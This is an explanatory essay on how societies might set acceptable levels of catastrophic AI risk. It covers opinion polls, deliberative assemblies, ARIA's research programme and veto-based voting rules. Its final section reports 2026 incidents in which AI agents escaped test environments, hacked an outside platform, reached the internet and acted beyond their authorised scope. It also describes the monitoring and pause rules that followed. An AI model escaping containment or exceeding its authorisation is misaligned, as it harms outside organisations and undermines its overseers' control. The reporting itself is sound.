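Asking separately about a harm's likelihood and its impact helps show where people disagree. Evidence about the harm's causes might bring voters and researchers together if they differ over how likely it is, but they need to discuss its effects if they differ over how bad it would be. Neither rating shows how much risk a person would accept for a given benefit. The question about pace was limited to what to do "about risks from advanced AI" and did not mention any gains that a slowdown would postpone.

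Both samples were also weak. The survey team emailed 8,000 researchers and only 120 agreed to take part, so unusually worried or relaxed researchers could be overrepresented. The team weighted the voters' answers to match the electorate, which left the sample with about as much information as 140 randomly chosen people. A result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

### Polls in 2025 and 2026

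Larger polls since then have generally found majorities for caution. In the United States, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of them preferred stricter regulation even when told that the country might lose its lead in AI as a result. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 percent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

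The Change Research question is more informative because it includes a downside. Almost anyone would want an off switch that had none. But losing a lead to China affects the nation's position, and someone who would accept that might still object to waiting ten years for a cancer treatment.

Almost two-thirds of people in Australia thought AI was moving too fast, according to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The campaign conducted its poll from 20 to 28 January (Calabrese, 2026, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*). Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a delay of six months or 60 years.

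Few polls test whether people reject AI altogether. In a US survey published in July by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about 49.5 percent of respondents disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI "regardless of the potential benefits", and 35.6 percent agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. At most about half of the respondents can therefore hold a "protected" value against AI of the kind Baum describes, which no benefit could outweigh, and some of that half may be undecided.

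### A choice experiment in seven countries

A choice experiment shows people pairs of options that differ in several features and asks which they prefer. Researchers vary these features at random to estimate how much each one affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each respondent compared proposed rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The rules aimed at safety or innovation, relied on governments or technology firms, and operated nationally or internationally.

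Safety had the largest effect on respondents' choices. They chose a proposal aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and one aimed at innovation about 44 percent of the time. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The results varied by country.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government or firms | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
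| United Kingdom | Strong preference | Government | International |
| Germany | Strong preference | Government | International |
| United States | Strong preference | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Somewhat weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not statistically significant | Government | National |

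The United States and China lead in AI, and they are the two countries where people did not favour international rules. A global decision about a release would need both to cooperate. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and senior jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. This difference is consistent with Growiec and Prettner's worry that leaders may tolerate more risk than the public, although the experiment did not cover extinction.

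The experiment shows that people prefer safety to innovation, but not how much innovation they would give up for a given gain in safety, because the proposals contained no probabilities or delays. No choice experiment seems to have varied the chance of an AI catastrophe, the size of the benefits and the length of the wait together.

A suitable study could offer respondents many pairs of plans like these:

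| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Now | In 10 years |
| Chance that the release kills most people | 2% | 0.5% |
| Extra years of life if the release succeeds | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the answers fit a formula in which each percentage point of risk lowers a plan's score by 0.6 and each year of delay lowers it by 0.03. Plan A then scores −1.2 and Plan B scores −0.6. In the standard model for such data, the share of people choosing B is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65 percent. A year of delay lowers a plan's score as much as 0.03/0.6 = 0.05 percentage points of risk. If some pairs included a plan never to release, researchers could estimate the highest risk at which people would still go ahead.

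The researchers would have to vary the risk over a wide range, because people may treat a fall from 5 to 4 percent differently from a fall from 1 percent to zero. They would also have to define catastrophe, state who receives the benefits and say what happens to people who die during the delay. They could include a few pairs in which one plan is better in every respect, to identify respondents who were not paying attention. Some people will not believe the numbers they are shown, so the survey should ask afterwards what risk they had in mind.

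### Why an answer is not yet a threshold

Small changes in a poll's wording can change its results considerably. In a 2026 Lowy Institute poll, 64 percent of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite. The Safe AI Campaign's poll found that 46 percent thought the risks outweigh the benefits. Almost everyone in the Lowy poll took a side, so the 18-point gap may come mostly from how easily respondents could give a neutral answer. A group that requires majority support would reach opposite conclusions from the two polls.

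Answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9 percent of the population would mention AI. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25 percent of 3,543 Australians thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years. The countries and questions differ, but a person can agree that a danger exists without ranking it among the top three.

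Many surveys also cannot record very small probabilities. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, participants estimated likelihoods on a slider that moved in steps of 1 percent. Someone who thought extinction had a 1 in 10,000 chance had to choose between zero and 1 percent, which is 100 times too high. Questions about acceptable risk need a finer scale, since the Australian answers imply limits from about one in a million to more than 1 percent. Researchers can express small risks as a number of deaths in a population or compare them with familiar dangers. But the comparison may influence the answer. For example, a question that mentions aviation could produce a lower limit than one that mentions heart surgery.

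Survey questions about delaying AI rarely include what would be lost by waiting. Roughly 620 million people will die during a ten-year delay, and leaving out this number makes the delay seem less harmful than it may be. But if a question includes the full number, respondents may think that AI could have saved all of those people.

Answers about pace also combine beliefs with values, as did the researchers' answers that Sandle reported. Imagine two towns where 60 percent of residents oppose a release. In one, the opponents think the risk is 20 percent and would accept 10 percent. In the other, they think it is 1 percent and would accept 0.1 percent. If a new safety method cuts everyone's estimate by three quarters, opposition disappears in the first town, where the estimate falls to 5 percent, but continues in the second, where 0.25 percent is still too high.

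Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Some apparent caution may therefore reflect what people believe about AI rather than how much risk they would accept. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) offers one way to separate the two. In its survey, 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts rated the same scenarios for the coming decade, including one in which AI destroys humanity, on separate scales for risk, benefit and overall value.

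Trust also complicates the answers. Of the Australians Noetel describes, only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. Some might accept a release if a regulator had approved it but refuse it, at the same stated risk, if a company were acting alone. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine trust and perceived risk as separate possible influences on views about slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. A risk threshold from a survey may apply only to the institution that respondents imagined would be in charge.

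### Whether older people want an earlier launch

In polls, older people tend to be more cautious about AI, whereas Bostrom's model predicts that self-interested people with fewer years left will want an earlier launch. In the US poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group. Most younger adults agreed, but a third thought the pace was about right. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rises with age across the seven countries they studied, and Roy Morgan found that older Australians were more sceptical of AI.

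These results are only indirect evidence, because none of the questions involved a treatment that might extend older people's lives. An 80-year-old who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of chatbots and online fraud. Older people may also expect a higher risk or doubt the benefits would arrive in time. Bostrom says they might also put their grandchildren's safety first. A single poll also cannot separate the effect of being old from that of having grown up before personal computers.

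The Australian questions come closer, since they specify a benefit or a reduction in risk. The table shows how people should answer if they care only about their own years of life and discount those years at 3 percent a year.

| Years left to live | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more years | Years left after a successful launch at which a 10-year delay stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 11 |
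| 40 | 15% | 53 |
| 60 | 9% | 93 |

The last column uses the survey's fall in risk from 5 to 0.5 percent. A person with ten years left to live should oppose the delay if a successful launch would raise that to more than 11 years. Someone with 60 years left should support the delay unless success would raise that to more than 93.

Half of the Australians refused a 1 percent risk in return for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change. The thresholds in the table are far higher at all three ages, so this kind of self-interest cannot explain their answers. They may care about people not yet born, consider extinction worse than the sum of individual deaths, or object to anyone gambling with other people's lives.

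A group that assigned each member a launch date from a mortality table could therefore give the oldest members an earlier date than they would vote for. To find out what they want, someone would have to tell them the possible benefits and the risk, and then ask.

### Citizens who hear the arguments first

Ordinary polls collect quick reactions to an unfamiliar subject. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to find out what people would think after learning more. Organisers usually select participants by lot so that the group resembles the wider population. They also usually give participants balanced information and let them question experts and talk in small groups. A deliberative poll also asks participants the same questions before and after this process, while an assembly usually ends with recommendations.

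Most leading AI companies have tried processes of this general kind. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's Community Forums, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, an OpenAI grant programme and a Google DeepMind project. In the Anthropic trial, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. It later used one of the principles to help train a model that it released to the public.

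The Anthropic participants were deciding how an AI system should behave, which a company can change later. An assembly would find it harder to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. Its members would need to understand why forecasters disagree by a factor of more than 100, and the choice of expert witnesses could largely determine what the members conclude about the danger. The organisers could limit this influence by asking members for the highest risk they would accept before showing them any estimate of the actual risk.

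The effect of an assembly depends on how much power it has. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish six levels. Applied to the release of an AI system, they would work as follows:

- Level 0: the company decides alone.
- Level 1: an assembly advises, and the company interprets the advice as it likes.
- Level 2: the assembly's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand.
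- Level 3: the decision is binding.
- Level 4: a condition set in advance, such as a planned release, automatically starts a binding process.
- Level 5: democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

The Anthropic trial arguably reached Level 1. A binding decision can end on a set date or when a condition is met, such as a model passing a particular test. By setting a condition, an assembly could order a pause without guessing how long safety work will take. But Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to a higher level if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because that could bind everyone to a bad decision.

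A public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 shows what can go wrong without random selection. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before taking audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

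Survey participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. This overstates the change, because the median can move only from one range to another. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants did not change their answer.

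The participants who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but these numbers are too small to show a trend. The newcomers may have learned something important, or they may have been easier to persuade. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no comparison group that heard a different speaker. Participants may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously.

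People who choose to attend an evening talk on a book with that title differ from the general public. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70 percent of US voters agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. Opinion may have changed between surveys, but the voters and undergraduates alone differed by about 30 points, so the result depends heavily on who answers.

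The missing answers add uncertainty even about the people in the room. Of the 89 who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk. The share for the whole audience could be anywhere from about 16 percent, if none of the other 91 or so attendees raised theirs, to about 67 percent, if all of them did. The survey asked how likely catastrophe was and how much priority it deserved, but not what chance of it anyone would accept for the benefits of AI.

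## A British programme on collective consent to risk

A survey can record how much risk each person would accept, but a group still needs a rule for turning those answers into limits on what a developer may do. In October 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, offered £3.4 million for work on this and related problems. In September 2026 one of the teams it chose published a theory of collective consent under which minorities can veto some options and larger minorities can veto more.

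### What the agency asked for

The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was part of a £59 million programme to develop AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other systems' behaviour against a model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. A specification might limit the probability of a blackout, but no proof can determine what that limit should be.

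ARIA therefore invited economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to work on several problems, including:

- how representative groups can deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds
- how people with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances can bargain
- how to draw "societal risk curves", which show how often harms of each size occur or may occur
- how organisations that develop powerful AI can take the risks to everyone else into account.

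A bargaining method starts from what each side would get without an agreement. The best-known one, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the two sides' gains over that fallback and picks the option with the highest product. Suppose two groups must agree on a risk cap, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a developer may release a system.

| Risk cap | Gain to Group A | Gain to Group B | Sum | Product |
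|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 1% | 5 | 6 | 11 | 30 |
| 5% | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 |

A planner who adds up the gains would choose the 5 percent cap, while Nash's method leads to the 1 percent cap. Multiplying the gains makes it unnecessary to compare the groups' well-being, because doubling one group's scale doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But the result depends heavily on the fallback. If Group A could gain 4 by releasing a system alone, its gains from an agreement would fall to −2, 1 and 8, and Nash's method would lead to the 5 percent cap.

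### A curve of frequency against harm

Engineers in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation draw societal risk curves, also called F-N curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people.

Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. Its engineers expect nine accidents that each kill 10 people every 1,000 years, nine that each kill 1,000 people every 10,000 years, and one that kills 100,000 people every 10,000 years. The public has agreed on a limit of F = 0.1/N.

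| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of accidents at least this deadly (F) | Agreed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Within the limit |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too high |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 times too high |

The system causes about 11 expected deaths a year, and the rarest accident accounts for 10 of them. The system passes the test for small accidents but fails it badly for large ones, which an engineer couldn't see from the average alone.

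The slope of the limit reflects the group's attitude to large disasters. Under F = 0.1/N, an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 100 times as rare. Someone who finds large disasters especially bad might prefer F = 1/N², under which it must be 10,000 times as rare. A group that chooses both the height and the slope of its limit is voting on two dimensions, so majority votes can cycle, with each option losing to another, as they did over a slowdown and a pause.

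ARIA wants to adapt these curves to high-stakes AI, but they are hard to extend to extinction. For 8 billion deaths, the limit of 0.1/N allows a yearly risk of one in 80 billion, which nobody could verify. Jones's planner, with a curvature of 2 and 10 percent growth, would accept a one-time risk of 4.9 percent. Much of the difference arises because the planner weighs the risk against a benefit, while the curve limits harm regardless of what people gain.

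### Six teams and a change of direction

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for this part of the programme lists six projects.

| Institution and leaders | Subject |
|---|---|
| University of Warwick (Markus Brill) | Combining people's preferences about the safety of AI systems |
| AI & Democracy Foundation (Aviv Ovadya) | Writing specifications for AI through public deliberation |
| Institute for Law & AI (Cullen O'Keefe) | AI systems that obey the law |
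| Centre for Future Generations (Alex Petropoulos) | Using AI to help govern the organisations that develop advanced AI |
| Meaning Alignment Institute (Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe) | Building a research field around formal models of society |
| University of Birmingham (Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe) and the German research centre CISPA (Yang Zhang) | Verifying that AI is safe while protecting privacy |

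Brill's and Ovadya's projects are the most relevant to how a group sets its limits. Ovadya also co-wrote the six-level scale of power for citizens' assemblies. Brill's project funded the 2026 paper on collective consent.

The programme has since changed. Its director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that AI had advanced faster than expected and that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building verification tools, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity applications. Ammann kept the research on combining people's views of acceptable risk, including cases where their risk attitudes are partly unknown, and ARIA left the existing teams' contracts unchanged. But if developers don't have to use gatekeepers, it is less clear who would enforce a limit the public had agreed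 on.

### Consent to a list of options

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions in which a group rules out unacceptable options and leaves the final choice for later. A medical review board does this when it decides which treatments doctors may use. Unlike most elections, which pick one winner, such a decision may permit any number of options, including all or none. Each permitted option must be defensible on its own because it could become the final choice.

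Every member gives two kinds of information, a ranking of the options and a list of those they accept. The two must be consistent, so a person who accepts one option also accepts everything they rank above it. The group can then exclude an option for any of three reasons:

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

Dong and colleagues also require that the group can name the people or options responsible for each exclusion. They see their rules as a complement to citizens' assemblies, for use when members still disagree after discussion.

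### Ten people and five risk caps

Suppose a group of ten considers five options: no release, or a release under a risk cap of 0.1, 1, 5 or 20 percent. Seven permissive members accept all five options. The three cautious members prefer lower caps and reject any cap above 0.1 percent.

The simplest rule is an approval threshold, which permits every option that at least a given share of members accept. A majority threshold permits all five options here, because seven of the ten members accept even the 20 percent cap. The rule doesn't account for how much the other three dislike that cap.

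The disapproval veto core protects minorities by giving each person an equal share of veto power. It adapts a rule that Hervé Moulin, who also devised the phantom votes described earlier, proposed in 1981. A coalition of k people out of n can remove an option if all of them reject it and

k / n > L / m

where m is the number of options on the list and L is the number that at least one coalition member ranks no higher than the option in question, including the option itself. The left side works like a budget and the right side like a price. To remove an option, the coalition must be able to afford everything that any of its members likes no better.

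The cautious members have a budget of 3/10. Removing the 20 percent cap uses 1/5, which is within that budget. Removing the 5 percent cap would use 2/5, more than they have, because the total must also cover the 20 percent cap, which they like even less. The disapproval veto core therefore removes only the 20 percent cap.

Dong and colleagues prove that this is the least a group must exclude if its protection for minorities is to meet three conditions. First, when a group splits into two camps with opposite rankings, and one camp rejects everything, that camp must be able to block its worst options in proportion to its size. Second, whether a coalition can block an option must depend only on its own members' answers. Third, a coalition must keep its block if a member comes to prefer more options to the blocked one, or starts to accept other options.

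### Weighing opponents against supporters

The disapproval veto core may permit something that nobody accepts. Suppose three countries must choose one of four organisations to run an AI system. Each country rejects a different one of the first three organisations and ranks it last. All three countries also reject the fourth organisation and rank it second to last. Each country has a budget of 1/3, and removing its last choice uses 1/4, so the countries remove the first three organisations. The disapproval veto core therefore permits only the fourth, even though two of the three countries accept each of the organisations it excludes.

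Doubling everyone's budget would guarantee that a majority can always block an option it rejects, but it would also double the power of the smallest minorities. It could also cause a blocked option to be permitted when new opponents join. Suppose 21 people out of 100 reject the 5 percent cap as too high and the rest accept it. The 21 have a doubled budget of 42/100, which is more than the 2/5 needed to remove the cap. Six more people then join who reject the same cap as too low. The budget of the original 21 falls to 42/106, just under 2/5, and the newcomers rank the options too differently to help them. The group now permits the 5 percent cap even though more people reject it.

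The approval-weighted veto core avoids both problems by comparing the coalition with the option's supporters instead of the whole group. If a people accept the option, a coalition that rejects it can remove it when

k / a > L / m

The rule also excludes any option that nobody accepts. New opponents who reject an option don't change a, so they can't weaken an existing veto. The table shows the share of the list that a minority can remove whatever everyone else does.

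| Minority's share of the group | Disapproval veto core | Doubled budgets | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| 45% | 45% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Small minorities have little more power than under the disapproval veto core, while a coalition close to half the group can block almost everything.

Among the ten people, seven support each of the 1, 5 and 20 percent caps, so the cautious members' veto power is 3/7, or about 43 percent. This is enough to remove the 5 percent cap, which requires 40 percent, but not the 1 percent cap, which requires 60 percent. The approval-weighted veto core removes the 5 and 20 percent caps and permits the other three options.

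This extra power can exclude every option. Moulin showed that proportional veto power is the most a rule can guarantee without this sometimes happening. In the example of the three countries, the approval-weighted veto core permits none of the four organisations.

### Options that everyone accepts

The third reason to exclude an option is that there is a better alternative. Dong and colleagues argue that a group shouldn't permit an option that some people reject if there is another that everyone accepts. They apply this idea with the disapproval Smith set, which compares options in pairs. A person counts in favour of option X over option Y if they accept X and reject Y, or if they reject both and rank X higher. Someone who accepts both counts for neither.

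X beats Y if more people count in X's favour than in Y's. Because these comparisons can form cycles, the Smith set permits every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of wins or ties. If some options are acceptable to everyone, it permits only those.

All ten people accept both the no-release option and the 0.1 percent cap, so the Smith set permits only those two. It can also be applied after the approval-weighted veto core. This combination satisfies all three principles and gives the same result here.

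| Option | People who accept it | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Disapproval Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 0.1% cap | 10 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 1% cap | 7 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Removed |
| 5% cap | 7 | Permitted | Permitted | Removed | Removed |
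| 20% cap | 7 | Permitted | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The permissive members' preferences don't affect the Smith set. They may strongly prefer the 20 percent cap, but they accept all five options, so they count for neither side in any comparison. One cautious member would produce the same result in a group of a million if everyone else accepted all the options.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues applied the rules to five datasets:

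- CoVal, which OpenAI researchers published in 2026, contains people's rankings of four AI-written responses to ethical prompts. Participants could mark responses as unacceptable.
- The political data come from surveys of voters, mainly in French presidential elections.
- The kidney data combine 301 people's views on who should receive a transplant with 100 simulated patients in each case.
- The Moral Machine data treat 137 countries as voters on 100 randomly generated policies for self-driving cars, using their residents' answers to moral dilemmas.
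- The synthetic data simulate 50 voters choosing among five options.

The table counts the cases in which a rule permitted at least one option that violated a principle.

| Dataset | Cases | Disapproval veto core permits an option that under half accept | Majority threshold permits an option that a minority could veto under the disapproval veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
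| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |

The disapproval veto core sometimes permitted options with hardly any support. In the typical political case, only 4 percent of voters accepted the least popular permitted candidate. A rule based on average utility, which resembles the planner's method of adding up well-being, also failed to protect minorities in 27 of the 60 kidney cases.

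The approval-weighted veto core had no failures of either kind because its definition rules them out. The experiments do provide evidence of how often simpler rules fail. At least one option was acceptable to everyone in 175 of the CoVal cases and all the Moral Machine cases. In 132 of those CoVal cases and every Moral Machine case, the approval-weighted veto core also permitted options that fewer people accepted. Adding the Smith set, by design, removed these options.

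The data have limited bearing on decisions about AI risk. None of the datasets covers catastrophe, and in the kidney and Moral Machine data the researchers inferred which options people would accept. In the CoVal and political data, people answered directly, but some rejected an option that they ranked above one they accepted, so Dong and colleagues had to adjust these answers to fit their model. Many voters in the political surveys ranked only their favourites, so their rankings give little information about the options a minority would most want to veto.

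### Who writes the list

A coalition can veto a certain share of the options, so whoever writes the list can change which ones it blocks. Suppose a developer adds caps of 50 and 90 percent to the five options. All ten people reject them, and the approval-weighted veto core excludes both. But the cautious members now need a budget of more than 3/7 to remove the 20 percent cap, because they rank two more options below it. Their budget is exactly 3/7, so the group permits the 5 and 20 percent caps again.

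An opponent of release can do the reverse by instead adding caps of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 percent to the list. The share of members needed to remove the 1 percent cap then falls from 3/5 to 3/8, so the cautious members can remove it along with the 5 and 20 percent caps.

The problem remains if the group considers every possible cap instead of a list, because it must still choose a scale. The cautious members can remove every cap above 11.4 percent on a linear scale from 0 to 20 percent, but they can remove every cap above about 0.8 percent on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 20 percent, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance.

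Arrow's theorem includes a condition that is meant to prevent effects of this kind. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) calls it independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dong and colleagues prove a related result for consent. If a rule treats people and options equally, never excludes an option because more people accept it, and judges each option without regard to the others, it must be an approval threshold. A group that wants proportional vetoes therefore has to accept that whether an option is excluded will sometimes depend on which other options are listed.

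In simulations with between 5 and 50 options, the approval-weighted veto core permitted 27 to 30 percent of them. But the researchers generated those options at random, whereas a developer or campaigner would choose them to influence the result. An independent body could write the list, or each side could propose the same number of options, though both arrangements give somebody power over the result.

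### Rewards for false answers

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly and leave the effects of strategic answers to future work. In the ten-person example, a member can gain by lying. Suppose one permissive member likes the 0.1 percent cap best and no release second, but would also accept the 1 percent cap. If she falsely says that she rejects the 1 percent cap, four people oppose it and six support it. The coalition's budget rises to 4/6, which exceeds the price of 3/5, so the approval-weighted veto core removes the 1 percent cap.

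People who want a looser cap can also lie to get one. Suppose the permissive members prefer higher caps, and the group uses the approval-weighted veto core followed by the Smith set. If everyone answers honestly, only no release and the 0.1 percent cap remain. If three permissive members falsely say they reject both options, they get the same 3/7 budget as the cautious members, which is enough to remove both. The cautious members still remove the 5 and 20 percent caps, so the group permits only the 1 percent cap.

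False rankings can also undo the developer's trick of adding caps of 50 and 90 percent. The cautious members can pretend to prefer these to the 1 percent cap, which makes the 5 and 20 percent caps easier to remove. This is safe for them because nobody accepts the added caps. A median vote on a single cap avoids these incentives if preferences are single-peaked, but it does not protect a minority.

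### Irreversible harms and wanted benefits

The rules lead to very different waits, for example when the catastrophe probability starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, as in Bostrom's examples, and the permissive members choose the loosest cap the group permits.

| Rule | Loosest permitted cap | Years until the risk falls to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 20% | 8.7 |
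| Disapproval veto core | 5% | 21.9 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 1% | 37.1 |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then Smith set | 0.1% | 59.0 |

Lowering the cap from 20 percent to 1 percent delays release by about 28 years, during which about 1.8 billion people would die at current rates. An earlier release might have saved some of them. The lower cap also cuts the chance that everyone dies by 19 percentage points, which means about 1.5 billion fewer expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The approval-weighted veto core uses neither figure. It depends only on people's answers, so if those stayed the same, it would give the same cap whether AI could cure every disease or only make films cheaper.

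Even this veto is too weak for someone who thinks that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on others. The cautious members would accept a risk of at most 0.1 percent, but the group may expose them to ten times as much. Unlike a minority that loses an ordinary vote, they could not try to reverse the decision later if it led to extinction. The group could require 80 percent approval for each option, which would leave only two options, no release and the 0.1 percent cap. Dong and colleagues consider it an open question whether a natural rule can combine proportional vetoes for small minorities with a higher threshold, such as two-thirds.

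The same veto could also force a majority to take a risk it doesn't want. Suppose three of the ten people are seriously ill and want the system released early. They rank never releasing it last, and they reject both that option and the 0.1 percent cap. The other seven accept every option, but their first choice is never to release it. The approval-weighted veto core removes the two options the three reject, so the strictest option left is a 1 percent cap.

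The group could prevent this by taking "no release" off the list and keeping it as a fallback that nobody can veto. But with a shorter list, removing each option takes more veto power. In the original example, the veto power needed to remove the 5 percent cap would rise from 2/5 to 2/4, and the three cautious members would no longer have enough.

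## Laboratories and governments disputing the pace of AI in 2026

No AI company has adopted veto rules like these for its releases. In 2026 the executives of a few companies decided how fast to train and release their systems, and the US government occasionally stopped them. Their public statements were about safeguards, evaluators and delays, not the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept.

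### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded with several pauses. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

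OpenAI has a clear rule for smaller stops. Automated monitors watch its most capable models and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For the largest run, OpenAI said only that it wanted more evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as intended) before going ahead.

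In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research systems, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

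Two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses in a separate review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither group had verified the fixes. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

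OpenAI could stop and start again without the agreement of any rival or evaluator, although the risk extended well beyond the company. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations had no vote on whether to run the tests.

### Who can say no to a company

Companies have internal bodies that can object. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. The board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack skills, instead of a maximum probability of catastrophe. It also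 lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, who then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors, but they do not vote on individual releases.

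The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must determine whether a model's systemic risks, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, are acceptable, and must reduce any unacceptable risks before proceeding.

Under the code, each company sets its own criterion for acceptable risk. It must define measurable risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, justify them and leave a safety margin. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, but the code sets no common figure, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

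The US government used a blunter method, export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with them. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide access into restricted tiers. The government could clearly block a release, but its power to do so came from export law rather than from any public decision about acceptable risk.

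### The employees' letter

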